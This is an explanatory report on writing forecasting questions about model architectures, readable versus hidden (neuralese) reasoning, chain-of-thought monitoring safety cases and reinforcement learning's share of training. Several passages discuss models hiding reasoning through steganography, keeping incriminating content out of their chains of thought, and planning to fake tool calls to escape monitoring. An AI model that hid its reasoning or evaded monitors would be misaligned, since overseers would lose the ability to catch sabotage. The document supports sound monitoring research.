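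A designer can also move linear attention toward standard attention in steps. The exponential of x equals 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, and simple linear attention keeps only the term x, which here is q · k. A designer can keep the square as well, because the square of q · k is itself the dot product of two longer lists, which hold all the pairwise products of the entries in q and in k. With keys of length 128, the longer lists have 16,384 entries, so the table must be 128 times larger. Each further term brings the result closer to standard attention and needs much more memory, but no particular term marks the point where the layer becomes attention.

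In 2025, the company Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a modified version of Qwen3-14B, which is an ordinary transformer. Manifest AI kept most of the original network but replaced every attention layer with "power retention", which raises the dot product of query and key to a power and keeps a fixed-size memory. It then briefly trained the altered model.

Most developers keep some standard attention because a fixed-size memory cannot reproduce every detail of a long text. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, has seven layers of Mamba, a state-space design, for each attention layer. The Qwen Team compared the three-to-one mix in Qwen3.5 with full attention in every layer, using models with 25 billion weights trained on 480 billion tokens of text. The hybrid did better on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8%, against 49.9% for full attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) also reports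 that a hybrid beat full attention in fair comparisons. Developers therefore have a reason besides cost to keep adopting hybrids.

Experts disagree on how to use the word "transformer". In its comparison, the Qwen Team uses "Transformer" only for the model with full attention throughout, but *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes putting a purely recurrent layer inside a "standard Transformer-style block".

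### How existing questions draw the line

The Frankle–Rush wager leaves "Transformer-like" undefined. Leo Gao tried to fix this on Manifold with a relative distance. Gao's question resolves Yes if the leading language model is recognizable as a modified transformer, and No if its architecture is at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks. The question helpfully states its purpose, which is to detect a major paradigm shift, but a model could fall between the two conditions. The comparison is also hard to apply to linear attention, which is itself a form of recurrence. Brumby-14B, for example, could be classified as a recurrent network because of how it mixes tokens, or as a transformer with one part replaced because of the rest of its architecture. Traders on Gao's market asked about Mamba and diffusion models years ago, and the criteria still mention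 neither.

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* comes from a set of forecasting questions by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It compares the best future model with Llama 3, an open model from 2024, whose core idea "would be recognizable to someone in 2017." A reader from 2017 would probably recognize a lot in Kimi K3, including the recurrent memory, since recurrent networks were the standard design before the transformer. A model with recognizable parts is therefore not necessarily a transformer. The criteria explicitly count state-space and diffusion models as new architectures, but this makes LLaDA a new architecture even though its layers are nearly the same as Llama's.

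Matthew Barnett's question on Manifold permits many changes, including sparse attention, "kernelized" attention (the family that linear attention belongs to), recurrent layers combined with self-attention, and decoding many tokens in parallel. Barnett sets no minimum amount of attention, so a network with one attention layer and 92 recurrent ones would apparently qualify. The question also requires self-attention, feed-forward networks and positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position in the text. Raschka points out that Kimi K3 has no positional encoding in any layer, and Barnett permits different methods of positional encoding but doesn't mention leaving it out. A trader who had bet on No could argue that Kimi K3 therefore doesn't qualify, though this would be an odd reason to reject it, especially since the fading in its linear layers already makes the order of the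 tokens matter.

Oleg Eterevsky took the opposite approach in Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?*, listing changes that are too small to make a model new. These include changes to activation functions or normalization, minor changes to the attention calculation, and any other change after which Wikipedia still categorizes the model as a transformer. Hybrids aren't on the list, so their classification depends on Wikipedia, which traders can edit and which may have no article about the model. Eterevsky counts attention as new if it applies to something other than pairs of positions, especially if this makes the model much more efficient. The Qwen Team's sparse attention is much faster and scores pairs of a position and a block. It then applies ordinary attention to pairs of positions, so a model that uses it is probably still a transformer under these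 rules, but their wording makes a stronger case for counting this speed-up as new than for counting a hybrid as new.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has the most technical definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do what humans can across most kinds of mental work.) A model qualifies if attention does more than half of its mixing between tokens, measured by the number of weights in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space layers and recurrence do not. Linear attention is closely related to both of these, so the classification depends on what a layer is called. Gated DeltaNet, for example, can be described as either linear attention, which counts, or recurrence, which doesn't.

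If the facts are unclear, this question resolves based on how the developers describe their model. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists "New Architecture" as a key feature, but the company's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, describes the same components as "architectural updates". The download page for the newer model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the tag "Transformers", which could easily mislead a resolver because the tag refers to a software library.

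The table shows how each definition would most naturally classify eight models. "Yes" means the model counts as a transformer. DeepSeek V3.2 combines sparse attention with a mixture of experts.

| Model | Wager | Gao | Barnett | Eterevsky | Carlini | First AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | Unclear | Likely yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Likely yes |
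| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Unclear | Likely yes | Likely yes | Unclear | Unclear | Likely yes |
| Jamba | Unclear | Likely yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Brumby-14B | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mamba | Likely no | Likely no | Likely no | Likely no | No | No |

Jamba and Qwen3.5 both keep a minority of standard attention layers, but the AGI question classifies them differently because Jamba's other layers are state-space layers and Qwen3.5's use linear attention. Brumby-14B's classification is unclear under every definition. Barnett permits kernelized attention if it keeps "the core self-attention functionality", and people could reasonably disagree about whether Brumby's power retention does. Under Eterevsky's rules, replacing an exponential with a power might even count as a minor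 change to the attention calculation.

### One model, two opposite signals

Two other Manifold questions treat hybrids in opposite ways. In *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, the user Thib states that hybrids with transformer components do not count as a loss for transformers. In *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, Jasonb counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture. Jasonb also counts diffusion language models, but not the addition of a mixture of experts.

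If a hybrid like Kimi K3 became the best model in the world and every large laboratory copied it, Thib's market would move toward No, because a hybrid in the lead leaves less time for a design without attention to win before the deadline. Jasonb's market would move toward Yes. Researchers who each followed only one of these markets would therefore disagree about whether the transformer was becoming safer or a new architecture was arriving.

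Thib's market was at 16% in a copy from February 1, 2026, and Jasonb's was at 46% in a copy from August 15, 2025. The two questions set different conditions, so these numbers shouldn't be averaged, and the gap between them shouldn't be treated as a disagreement among forecasters. Apart from hybrids, Thib's question requires transformers to lose their lead across most of four fields, including computer vision and time series forecasting. Jasonb's requires only one model, but it must be about as good as transformers at most tasks and significantly better than earlier language models in some important way.

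Kimi K3 shows how hard these extra conditions can be to judge. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 converts computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. That gain seems significant, but the company credits it to new attention layers together with sparser experts and better training data, and Jasonb doesn't accept a mixture of experts as a new architecture. Moonshot also concedes in its launch post that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Qwen Team's comparison is better evidence because it held the training data constant, but Jasonb would still have to decide whether four percentage points are significant.

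Thib's rule is better for a group whose tools work on any model with some attention layers, since those tools would still work on hybrids. Jasonb's rule is closer to what a group needs if its tools require attention in every layer.

### Whether vague criteria capture intent better

Some forecasters will think that a vague standard applied by a sensible person captures a question's intent better than any list. The lists above give them good examples. Kimi K3 may fail Barnett's careful list over positional encoding, which hardly anyone would consider a paradigm shift. Under the AGI question, a mixture of experts counts only if the experts use attention, which they normally don't. Gao's vaguer standard handles both cases easily.

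If the standard is vague, the market price also reflects how traders expect the resolver to interpret it. The wager's market was at 64% in April 2026. Traders could have arrived at that price if they all expected a hybrid to lead and gave a 64% chance that Frankle and Rush would call it Transformer-like. They could also have arrived at it if they all agreed that hybrids count as Transformer-like and gave a 36% chance that a model without any attention would take over within nine months. A research group would respond differently to these two forecasts, but nobody can tell from the price how much each contributes.

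Vague definitions work worst when model designs change gradually, as they have so far. Developers have replaced most of the attention layers in some models and all of them in a few, and they have altered many of the rest. Gradual change also seems the most likely kind over the next few years. If a completely new design suddenly took over instead, nearly any definition would work, and a vague one would be the easiest to write.

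Writers can get most of the benefits of both approaches by stating the question's purpose and then classifying existing models by name. For example, a writer could state in the criteria that the question is about whether models still use attention to look up exact details, and that Jamba, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro count as transformers while Brumby-14B and Mamba don't. If traders later dispute how to classify a new model, the resolver would ask which of these it most resembles. Adding this takes a few minutes and gives traders firmer guidance than a secondhand report of what Rush once said. The classifications should go in the criteria because traders may never see an answer in the comments.

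### Measurable substitutes

A question can also avoid the word "transformer" and use a number instead, most obviously the share of layers with full attention. Moonshot AI lists 24 such layers out of 93 for Kimi K3, or about 26%. The question could be whether the share of full-attention layers in the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) will fall below 10% by a certain date.

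A definition based on the share of full attention would have given a false alarm in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear-attention layers of Kimi K3 but uses sparse attention in the other 24, so its share of full attention is zero. Few people noticed the change at first. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, written after the announcement but before the weights came out, Maier (2026) described the new model as differing mainly in its later training. The Qwen Team made the same switch partway through training a single model, so the answer to a forecasting question could depend on which saved version the resolver looked at.

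It is safer to count every layer that can attend to any earlier token, whether its attention is full or sparse. Another measure is whether the model's memory use grows with the length of the text. The table compares the three.

| Model | Layers with full attention | Layers that can reach any earlier token | Memory grows with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 26% | 26% | Yes |
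| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0% | 26% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Jamba | 12.5% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 hybrid | 0% | 0% | No |
| Brumby-14B | 0% | 0% | No |
| Mamba | 0% | 0% | No |

Half of the mixing layers in the *Gated DeltaNet-2* hybrid use attention, but only within a window of recent tokens, so all three measures group it with Mamba. This is awkward because a group that studies how attention heads work would still find plenty of them in the model. None of the measures would detect diffusion, because the diffusion model LLaDA has attention in every layer.

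The share of layers that use attention can also be a misleading measure of how much a model relies on it. Chen and colleagues trained small models to retrieve exact items from earlier in a sequence. One with a fixed memory of 64 numbers got 99.4% of the answers wrong, but the errors disappeared when they added a single layer of full attention. The comparison wasn't equal, because the extra layer also gave the model more memory, but it does show that attention can be indispensable even when few layers use it. The share can also overstate the role of attention. *What Broke & Why* reports that in one model without a certain fix, the first token received 46.7% of the attention, whatever the text was about. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, a layer that can reach a million tokens reads about 0.2% of them at each step.

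Whether memory grows is easy to check and hard to dispute, but one attention layer is enough for a Yes, so the answer would not change until the last one was removed. Asking how much memory each token needs would give an earlier signal, but developers also reduce that amount by compressing keys and values. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes attention layers in one of Moonshot's models that store 576 numbers per token for all their heads together. Memory per token could therefore fall sharply in a model that still used attention in every layer.

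A group that relies on a particular tool could ask whether the tool will still work, instead of how to classify the new model's architecture. *TokenGate* (2026) describes a method that saves computing power by discarding unimportant tokens, partly by adjusting attention scores. In its smallest test on a hybrid, with Qwen3.5-2B, only 6 of the 24 layers had such scores. The other 18 held a summary from which single tokens can't be removed, so the method had to be adapted. A question could ask whether a named interpretability tool will run, without changes to its method, on at least half the layers of the leading open-weight model. This is much closer to what the group needs to know than whether the model is a transformer. But the answer could be No because of a trivial software problem that is fixed a week later, or Yes because the tool runs but its results are now meaningless. The criteria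 should therefore require the tool to reproduce a known result on the new model, and allow a few weeks for repairs.

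## Defining reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden states

The monitoring group needs a definition of readable reasoning rather than a definition of a transformer. Several people have written public questions that depend on such a definition, but their definitions classify some existing designs differently. Following one intermediate result through a model helps to compare them.

### Why an ordinary model has to write things down

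Suppose a model is adding a long list of numbers. During one pass, meaning one run through all its layers from first to last, one of the last layers works out that the running total is 417. If the model writes the token "417" at the end of that pass, the next pass starts from it and every layer can use the total. Otherwise, the early layers never receive it.

Attention lets later tokens read the hidden states of earlier ones, but a result from layer 80 is available only to the layers above it. Hidden reasoning can therefore spread across a whole text, but no single chain of it can be longer than one pass through the layers.

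A written token also carries much less information than a hidden state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token holds about 17 bits. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that this is roughly the size of a single number inside the model. The last layer holds thousands of such numbers.

Coconut, a method from Meta, avoids the bottleneck by feeding the last layer's output back into the first layer, so the total returns along with everything else the model had computed. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes how this lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once and continue only with the promising ones. Each hidden step adds another full pass to the chain.

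A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, giving each token 44 layers of processing. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a model whose repeated block can run any number of times. In most looped models, the hidden chain still ends when the model writes a token. Redwood Research describes an exception in which the loops share their stored keys and values. The first loop on a new token can then read what the last loop produced on an earlier one, so the hidden chain grows with the length of the text.

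Looped models became a practical concern in September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) described reports that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka notes that this doesn't confirm the report, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit the statement.

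### Roger's two conditions

Fabien Roger's definition, in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text*, counts operations. Only heavy ones such as matrix multiplications matter, and only if each has to wait for the one before. Roger counts two for the attention part of a layer and two for the feed-forward part, which comes to about 400 per pass for GPT-3. An AI "primarily uses text" if it meets two conditions:

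- Text bottlenecks: while the AI produces an answer, no path of more than 100,000 heavy operations avoids readable text.
- Long thoughts: the AI uses at least 1 million heavy operations in a row to produce the answer.

The text must make sense to at least some people, but it doesn't have to be an honest account of the reasoning. For scale, if a human neuron takes a millisecond to respond, as Roger supposes, a brain could do 100,000 steps in a row in 1 minute 40 seconds and a million in under 17 minutes.

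At 400 operations per pass, the bottleneck condition allows 250 passes in a row without text (100,000 / 400). The long-thoughts condition requires about 2,500 passes in total, so GPT-3 would meet it by writing 10,000 tokens but not 1,000.

Because both conditions must hold, the answer can be No for two reasons. The AI may reason in hidden states for thousands of steps, or it may be so good that it needs only 2,000 tokens of plain English, or 800,000 operations. Only the first would require the monitoring group to change its plans. A writer who borrows Roger's definition for a question about readability should therefore keep only the bottleneck condition, or ask about the two conditions separately.

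*13 Arguments* lowers the limit from 100,000 to 10,000, because current reasoning models perform at most about 500 operations per pass and a limit 200 times higher would miss a large change. Its example is Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers with five operations each, or 470 per pass. If a model of this size took 30 Coconut-style hidden steps, its longest path without text would be 14,100 operations, which is well below Roger's limit but above the stricter one.

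The two counts also use different conventions. *13 Arguments* counts attention as three operations, while Roger counts it as two. By Roger's method the same model has 376 operations per pass, so 25 hidden steps would come to 9,400 operations by his method and 11,750 by the method in *13 Arguments*, on opposite sides of the 10,000 limit. A question with a numerical limit therefore needs a worked count for a named model in its criteria.

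Even the stricter limit of 10,000 may be too high. The same writer's later post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, quotes an objection from the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts on circuit complexity about arguments of this type. Their view so far was that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. The post's own guess is that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough for a model to plan how to reliably fake its tool calls to escape monitoring, but that 10 or 20 times might be. Twenty times GPT-4's 470 operations per pass is 9,400, which is still under the limit. These are guesses, but they suggest that monitoring could become unreliable before a model passed a limit chosen to mark a clear break with today's models.

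### Schulz's markets and what they are for

Julian Schulz, who wrote the *Roadmap*, set up a group of markets to track the assumptions behind one kind of safety case. In this safety case, a developer first shows that a model cannot cause a catastrophe when it has to answer without a chain of thought, then shows that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought to plan one. Schulz wrote separate markets for different developments that could invalidate this argument.

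Two markets are about whether leading systems will still be reasoning models. Two more are about neuralese, and three are about chains of thought that can't be understood. A chain of thought might drift into a private language, contain a message hidden in innocent prose (steganography), or use ordinary words for concepts that no human expert can follow. The unreadable part counts only if it improves the model's performance and appears without special prompting.

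Manifold has two markets on neuralese. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* would resolve Yes when the safety case stopped applying to one leading model. *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* would resolve Yes only when no leading model reasoned purely through tokens. Between those two dates, a group that can choose which company's models to study could keep working on the ones that still reasoned purely through tokens.

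Under Schulz's definition, a model uses neuralese if its architecture lets an activation (a set of internal numbers) pass through some part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a discrete token. The definition doesn't involve counting operations. A model that writes tokens still qualifies if it also feeds activations back to earlier layers, but not if all its loops go through tokens, even when nobody can read those tokens.

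Coconut counts as a reasoning model in the two reasoning-model markets, so these markets would give no warning even if every company switched to it. Schulz requires only that the extra computation leave some artifact, which can be a list of hidden vectors, since researchers might learn to translate them.

### Tests based on reused weights and human understanding

Caleb Biddulph's test in the Manifold question *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space* is simpler. A model counts if it uses its weights to produce a hidden vector and then applies the same weights to that vector at least once more, with no natural-language token in between. When a trader asked about models with a repeated block, Biddulph said they would probably count.

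Timothy Johnson bases his definition on whether people can follow a model's reasoning, rather than on how the model works. His Manifold question, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, resolves Yes if they can't follow the thinking of a leading model used by millions. Johnson would probably include text that became unintelligible during training, and reasoning in a mixture of text, images and video. A trader objected that the boundary was fuzzy, since people might partly follow a diffusion model's steps, though less well than ordinary written reasoning. Johnson agreed and invited better suggestions. Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* similarly counted both nonsense tokens and hidden loops as opaque.

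Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) differs in asking for a date. Its title refers to the first public release and doesn't mention the state of the art, so a small research model could be enough. That would suit someone who wants to know when the technique first works, but it would be a poor guide to when the leading models will change. The word "recurrence" appears to exclude unreadable tokens. It could include a looped model or a linear-attention layer, depending on what recurs, so the title alone is not enough to decide those cases.

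### The same hard cases under each definition

The table shows whether a system counts as reasoning in hidden states under each definition. For Roger and *13 Arguments*, "Yes" means the system breaks the limit on operations without readable text. The first three rows assume 470 operations per pass or loop.

| System | Roger (100,000) | *13 Arguments* (10,000) | Schulz | Biddulph | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
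| Coconut with 30 hidden steps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely yes |
| Looped model, always two loops | No | No | Likely no | Yes | Likely no |
| Looped model, adjustable, run 64 times | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Words that have drifted into a private dialect | Yes | Unclear | No | Likely no | Yes |
| Newly invented tokens with no human meaning | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Readable text, with a state carried by linear attention | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Likely no | No |

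For looped models, Schulz's answer depends on whether the number of loops is fixed, which can be hard to find out. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be*, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with a "dial" set low for now, which OpenAI could easily turn up. Two companies could release models that behaved identically, and only the one with the dial would count. Biddulph's test avoids this difficulty but may be too broad. If the reports about Astra are right, the test would count Astra as latent reasoning even though it is no deeper than an ordinary model with more layers, and OpenAI still monitors its written reasoning.

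The definitions differ most on unreadable tokens. Roger's rule doesn't count a token that nobody understands as a bottleneck, so the hidden path continues through it, and a few hundred such tokens in a row are enough to pass 100,000 operations. Schulz treats the same tokens as discrete and leaves them to the markets on encoded reasoning. *13 Arguments* is inconsistent, because its definition requires human-understandable tokens but the post later excludes drift into "alien dialects" from neuralese. Redwood Research still counts words as text when ordinary training has garbled them, because the model first learned them from human writing, but it doesn't count tokens added to the vocabulary for private reasoning. The advantage of this rule is that a company can apply it before training a model, when nobody yet knows how readable its reasoning will be.

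The carried state in models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 is the least obvious case. Schulz's definition, read literally, already covers both models, because the table S goes through the same layer once for every token in the text and never becomes a word. Schulz probably didn't intend this, since the example in the criteria is about numbers fed back to earlier layers, and S stays in its own layer.

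For the operation limits, the result depends on how the resolver counts. If each update of S is one heavy operation, a text of more than 100,000 tokens breaks Roger's limit. But a linear-attention layer doesn't have to make its updates one at a time. Each has the form

S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + B_t

where A_t and B_t depend on the current token and not on S. Two updates in a row give

S_2 = (A_2 A_1) S_0 + (A_2 B_1 + B_2)

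which has the same form as one update. A computer can therefore merge neighboring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A million updates take 20 rounds.

A traditional recurrent network can't do this, because it puts its summary through a nonlinear function at every token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows that, for L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token, the depth of a transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), and that of a recurrent network in proportion to (L + T) log D. With 100 layers, a million tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, and ignoring constant factors, the depth is about 3,200 for the transformer and 12 million for the recurrent network. Redwood Research accordingly rates the increase in depth from linear attention as moderate, though it finds Kimi K3's extra depth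 somewhat concerning. Question writers who use an operation limit should say that it applies to the shortest equivalent calculation, regardless of the order in which the chips carry out the operations.

### Would companies want to switch?

Arguments for and against a transition to latent reasoning help question writers because each implies an event that would strengthen or weaken that argument. *13 Arguments* lists six for and seven against, without concluding which side is right.

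The best argument for switching to reasoning in hidden states is that text discards most of what a model has worked out. In principle, a model with hidden loops can do everything a model with a chain of thought can, and more, but it is harder to train. A transformer can process every position in a training text at once because the true words are already known. If each position needs the finished hidden state of the one before, the computer has to process them in order, which leaves most of its capacity unused. A deeper pass also takes longer, so a company can fit fewer examples into a training run of about six months.

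Reinforcement learning changes this balance because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway, so hidden recurrence is a relatively small disadvantage. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computing power as later training, but xAI implied in its announcement of Grok 4 that the two had become equal. It would be especially informative if a large laboratory converted a model pre-trained on text to latent reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the result outperformed a version that reasons in text with the same amount of computing power. Coconut did something like this on a small scale, with unimpressive benchmark scores.

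Reasoning in hidden states faces another obstacle. Roger thought English had an advantage because models can learn step-by-step reasoning from human text, while no comparable collection of hidden vectors exists. A model must also eventually produce essays and code, so if it reasoned in very different terms, it would have to translate its reasoning into text. This argument would be weaker if a model pre-trained with hidden recurrence performed as well as a transformer trained on the same text.

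For a long time the strongest evidence against a switch was that nobody had made latent reasoning work in a large model. The reports about Astra weaken that evidence, but the published record on looping suggests only a modest change. According to *How concerned should we be*, the 3.5-billion-weight model by Geiping and colleagues trained with up to 32 loops, Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion weights, used two. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two loops brought small gains and made training less stable. If that pattern holds, companies will use looping to save memory rather than to replace written reasoning. A question on whether any released model with more than 20 billion weights will use at least eight loops per token would test this, and could resolve within a year or two.

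Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But according to Raschka, running 22 layers twice takes about as much computing as running 44 separate layers, so such large savings seem unlikely in general.

Companies also have reasons to keep reasoning readable. Developers and customers use it to find out why a model went wrong, and some safeguards against misuse rely on reading the model's output. But Kahn mentions a commercial reason to hide reasoning, which is that it makes it harder for rivals to train a cheaper model on a company's outputs. *13 Arguments* suggests that laboratories would be unlikely to protect readability for long if latent reasoning turned out to be much more capable. After the Astra reports, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on readable reasoning. An agreed limit on depth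 would be good evidence that companies meant to restrict hidden reasoning, particularly if it included the developers furthest ahead with looping.

### Asking for a number instead

A question can ask how much hidden reasoning a model is capable of, so that nobody has to decide whether it "uses neuralese". Redwood Research's measure is the length of the longest path between readable points, counted in simple two-input steps. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, so for a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and a text of S tokens the depth is roughly

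L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a million tokens, this gives 60 × 85, or 5,100. Looping the whole network four times would give 20,400, and 30 steps of Coconut would give 153,000. No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000, so a threshold of 50,000 would leave ordinary models plenty of room to grow.

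These steps are much smaller than Roger's heavy operations. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so Roger's method gives it 104 operations. Redwood Research's worked example gives about 1,900 for the layers alone, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who count slightly differently, get 4,490 for the whole model. Their figure for Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer, is 11,662. If a question writer set a limit of "10,000 serial operations" without naming the counting method, a trader could argue that a 2025 model had already exceeded it.

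Measuring depth also requires a judgment about what is readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of a Google diffusion model that passes extra hidden numbers between its steps. The model is 28.6 times as deep as the comparable ordinary Gemma if those intermediate states are unreadable, but 1.1 times as deep if they are readable. The measure can also be misleading because Redwood Research's definition gives full weight to long chains of trivial calculations, a flaw to which Redwood attributes the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

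Another approach is to test what models can do when prevented from reasoning in text before answering. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report such tests by Redwood Research and its partners on 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The models answered questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as math, coding and tool use. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success rate against the time a person would need, then found the human time at which success was 50%. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes.

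This time horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Over two years, that implies growth by a factor of about 4, with a range from 2 to 21. Ward and colleagues project a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, or almost 10 minutes by 2030 if growth is at the slow end of the interval. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether it is being tested, but probably not to work out a long-term plan to gain power.

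The three-minute figure relies partly on human times estimated by Claude Opus 4.7 and on some questions that test recall more than reasoning. The team regards it as a lower bound, since a model might do better with more practice at answering immediately, or might hide reasoning inside an innocent-looking answer. The trend seems more reliable than the figure. It changed little when the team used only questions with measured human times or left out any one model, and the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas.

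Small changes in depth might have large effects on this measure. *How concerned should we be* reports, with low confidence, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's time horizon. Doubling the layers would then multiply the time horizon by about six, although extra loops probably help less than extra layers. If this is even roughly right, "within a factor of two of GPT-4" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model with twice GPT-4's depth could have a time horizon several times as long.

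The monitoring group might ask whether any publicly available model will reach a 50% time horizon of 10 minutes without written reasoning by the end of 2028, using the method of Ward and colleagues. The group can set the threshold at the point where it would stop trusting its monitor. This question would detect both a switch to latent reasoning and the slower growth that has happened without one. Its main weakness is that the answer depends on someone with access to the test data repeating the tests. The team shares that data only on request, to keep the test questions out of training sets.

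The time horizon doesn't cover everything that can make a model harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text. So a model can keep reasoning in plain English, and be no more capable of reasoning in its hidden states than before, while its monitors catch less. To detect that, a question would have to be about how often a monitor succeeds on a fixed set of sabotage tests.

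## Writing questions about training methods and the source of new capabilities

Definitions of transformers and of readable reasoning describe a finished model. Two models with identical layers can have learned in very different ways, so a question about how models learn needs its own definitions.

### The same network, trained two ways

Pre-training and reinforcement learning adjust the same weights in nearly the same way. In pre-training, the procedure moves each weight w in the direction that makes a human-written text more probable:

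change in w ∝ ∂/∂w log p(human text)

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the text is the model's own attempt at a task. The procedure multiplies the change by the gap between the attempt's score r and the average score b:

change in w ∝ (r − b) × ∂/∂w log p(model's attempt)

Neither formula refers to attention or any other kind of layer, so a company could move nearly all its effort from the first kind of training to the second without changing the answer to a question about transformers.

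But the model would learn different things, because reinforcement learning strengthens any attempt that scores highly, including one no person would have thought of. Research that relies on models having learned from people would become less useful. Replacing attention with linear attention changes neither formula, so it probably matters less for most alignment projects.

Part of this change may already have happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning was the cause, since it needs a grader. But this is only a match in timing, and it would be hard to turn into a percentage of new ability that came from reinforcement learning. The forum post *The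 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". One reason is that efficiency compares how much computing power two methods need to reach the same score, and an older method may never reach it. Question writers therefore need something easier to measure than the source of "most new ability".

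### Reinforcement learning's share of the computing power

The most direct question is whether reinforcement learning will use more than some fraction of a leading model's training compute. The answer depends heavily on how compute is counted. A common approximation is that a model with N weights needs 2N operations to process or generate a token and 6N to train on one.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with N parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 120 trillion × N operations. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts. The developer trains it on a quarter of those tokens, and a second model of the same size reads and grades all 10 trillion.

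| What counts as reinforcement learning | Operations (trillion × N) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the attempts | 15 | 11% |
| Learning and writing | 35 | 23% |
| Learning, writing and grading | 55 | 31% |

A question with a 25% threshold would resolve No under the first two rules and Yes under the third. The criteria should also cover abandoned training runs.

Leading developers seldom publish the numbers. xAI's hint that the two stages had become equal for Grok 4 is unusual. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is more typical. It reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from reinforcement learning, meaning that performance rises by the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. This is evidence that the method kept working, but it doesn't show what fraction of the computing budget went to reinforcement learning.

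A log-linear trend also makes the share a poor guide to how much ability reinforcement learning supplies. Suppose every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 10 points on a benchmark. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pre-training budget adds 10 points and takes its share of the total from 1% to 9%. Raising it from 10% to 100% of the pre-training budget adds another 10 points but takes the share from 9% to 50%. A question about the share would therefore make the second step look like a much bigger change, although the model improved by the same amount in both.

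### Comparing models with and without text pre-training

An experiment could show more about the source of a model's ability than an accounting rule could. Researchers would pre-train one of two copies of a network on text, then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. Suppose the pre-trained copy scores 20% on a benchmark before reinforcement learning and 80% after, while the other copy ends at 0%. Reinforcement learning added 60 of the 80 points, so it seems to be the main source of the model's ability. But without pre-training, the model loses all 80 points. Both descriptions are correct, so a question about where "most" of the ability comes from has no answer until the writer picks one of the comparisons.

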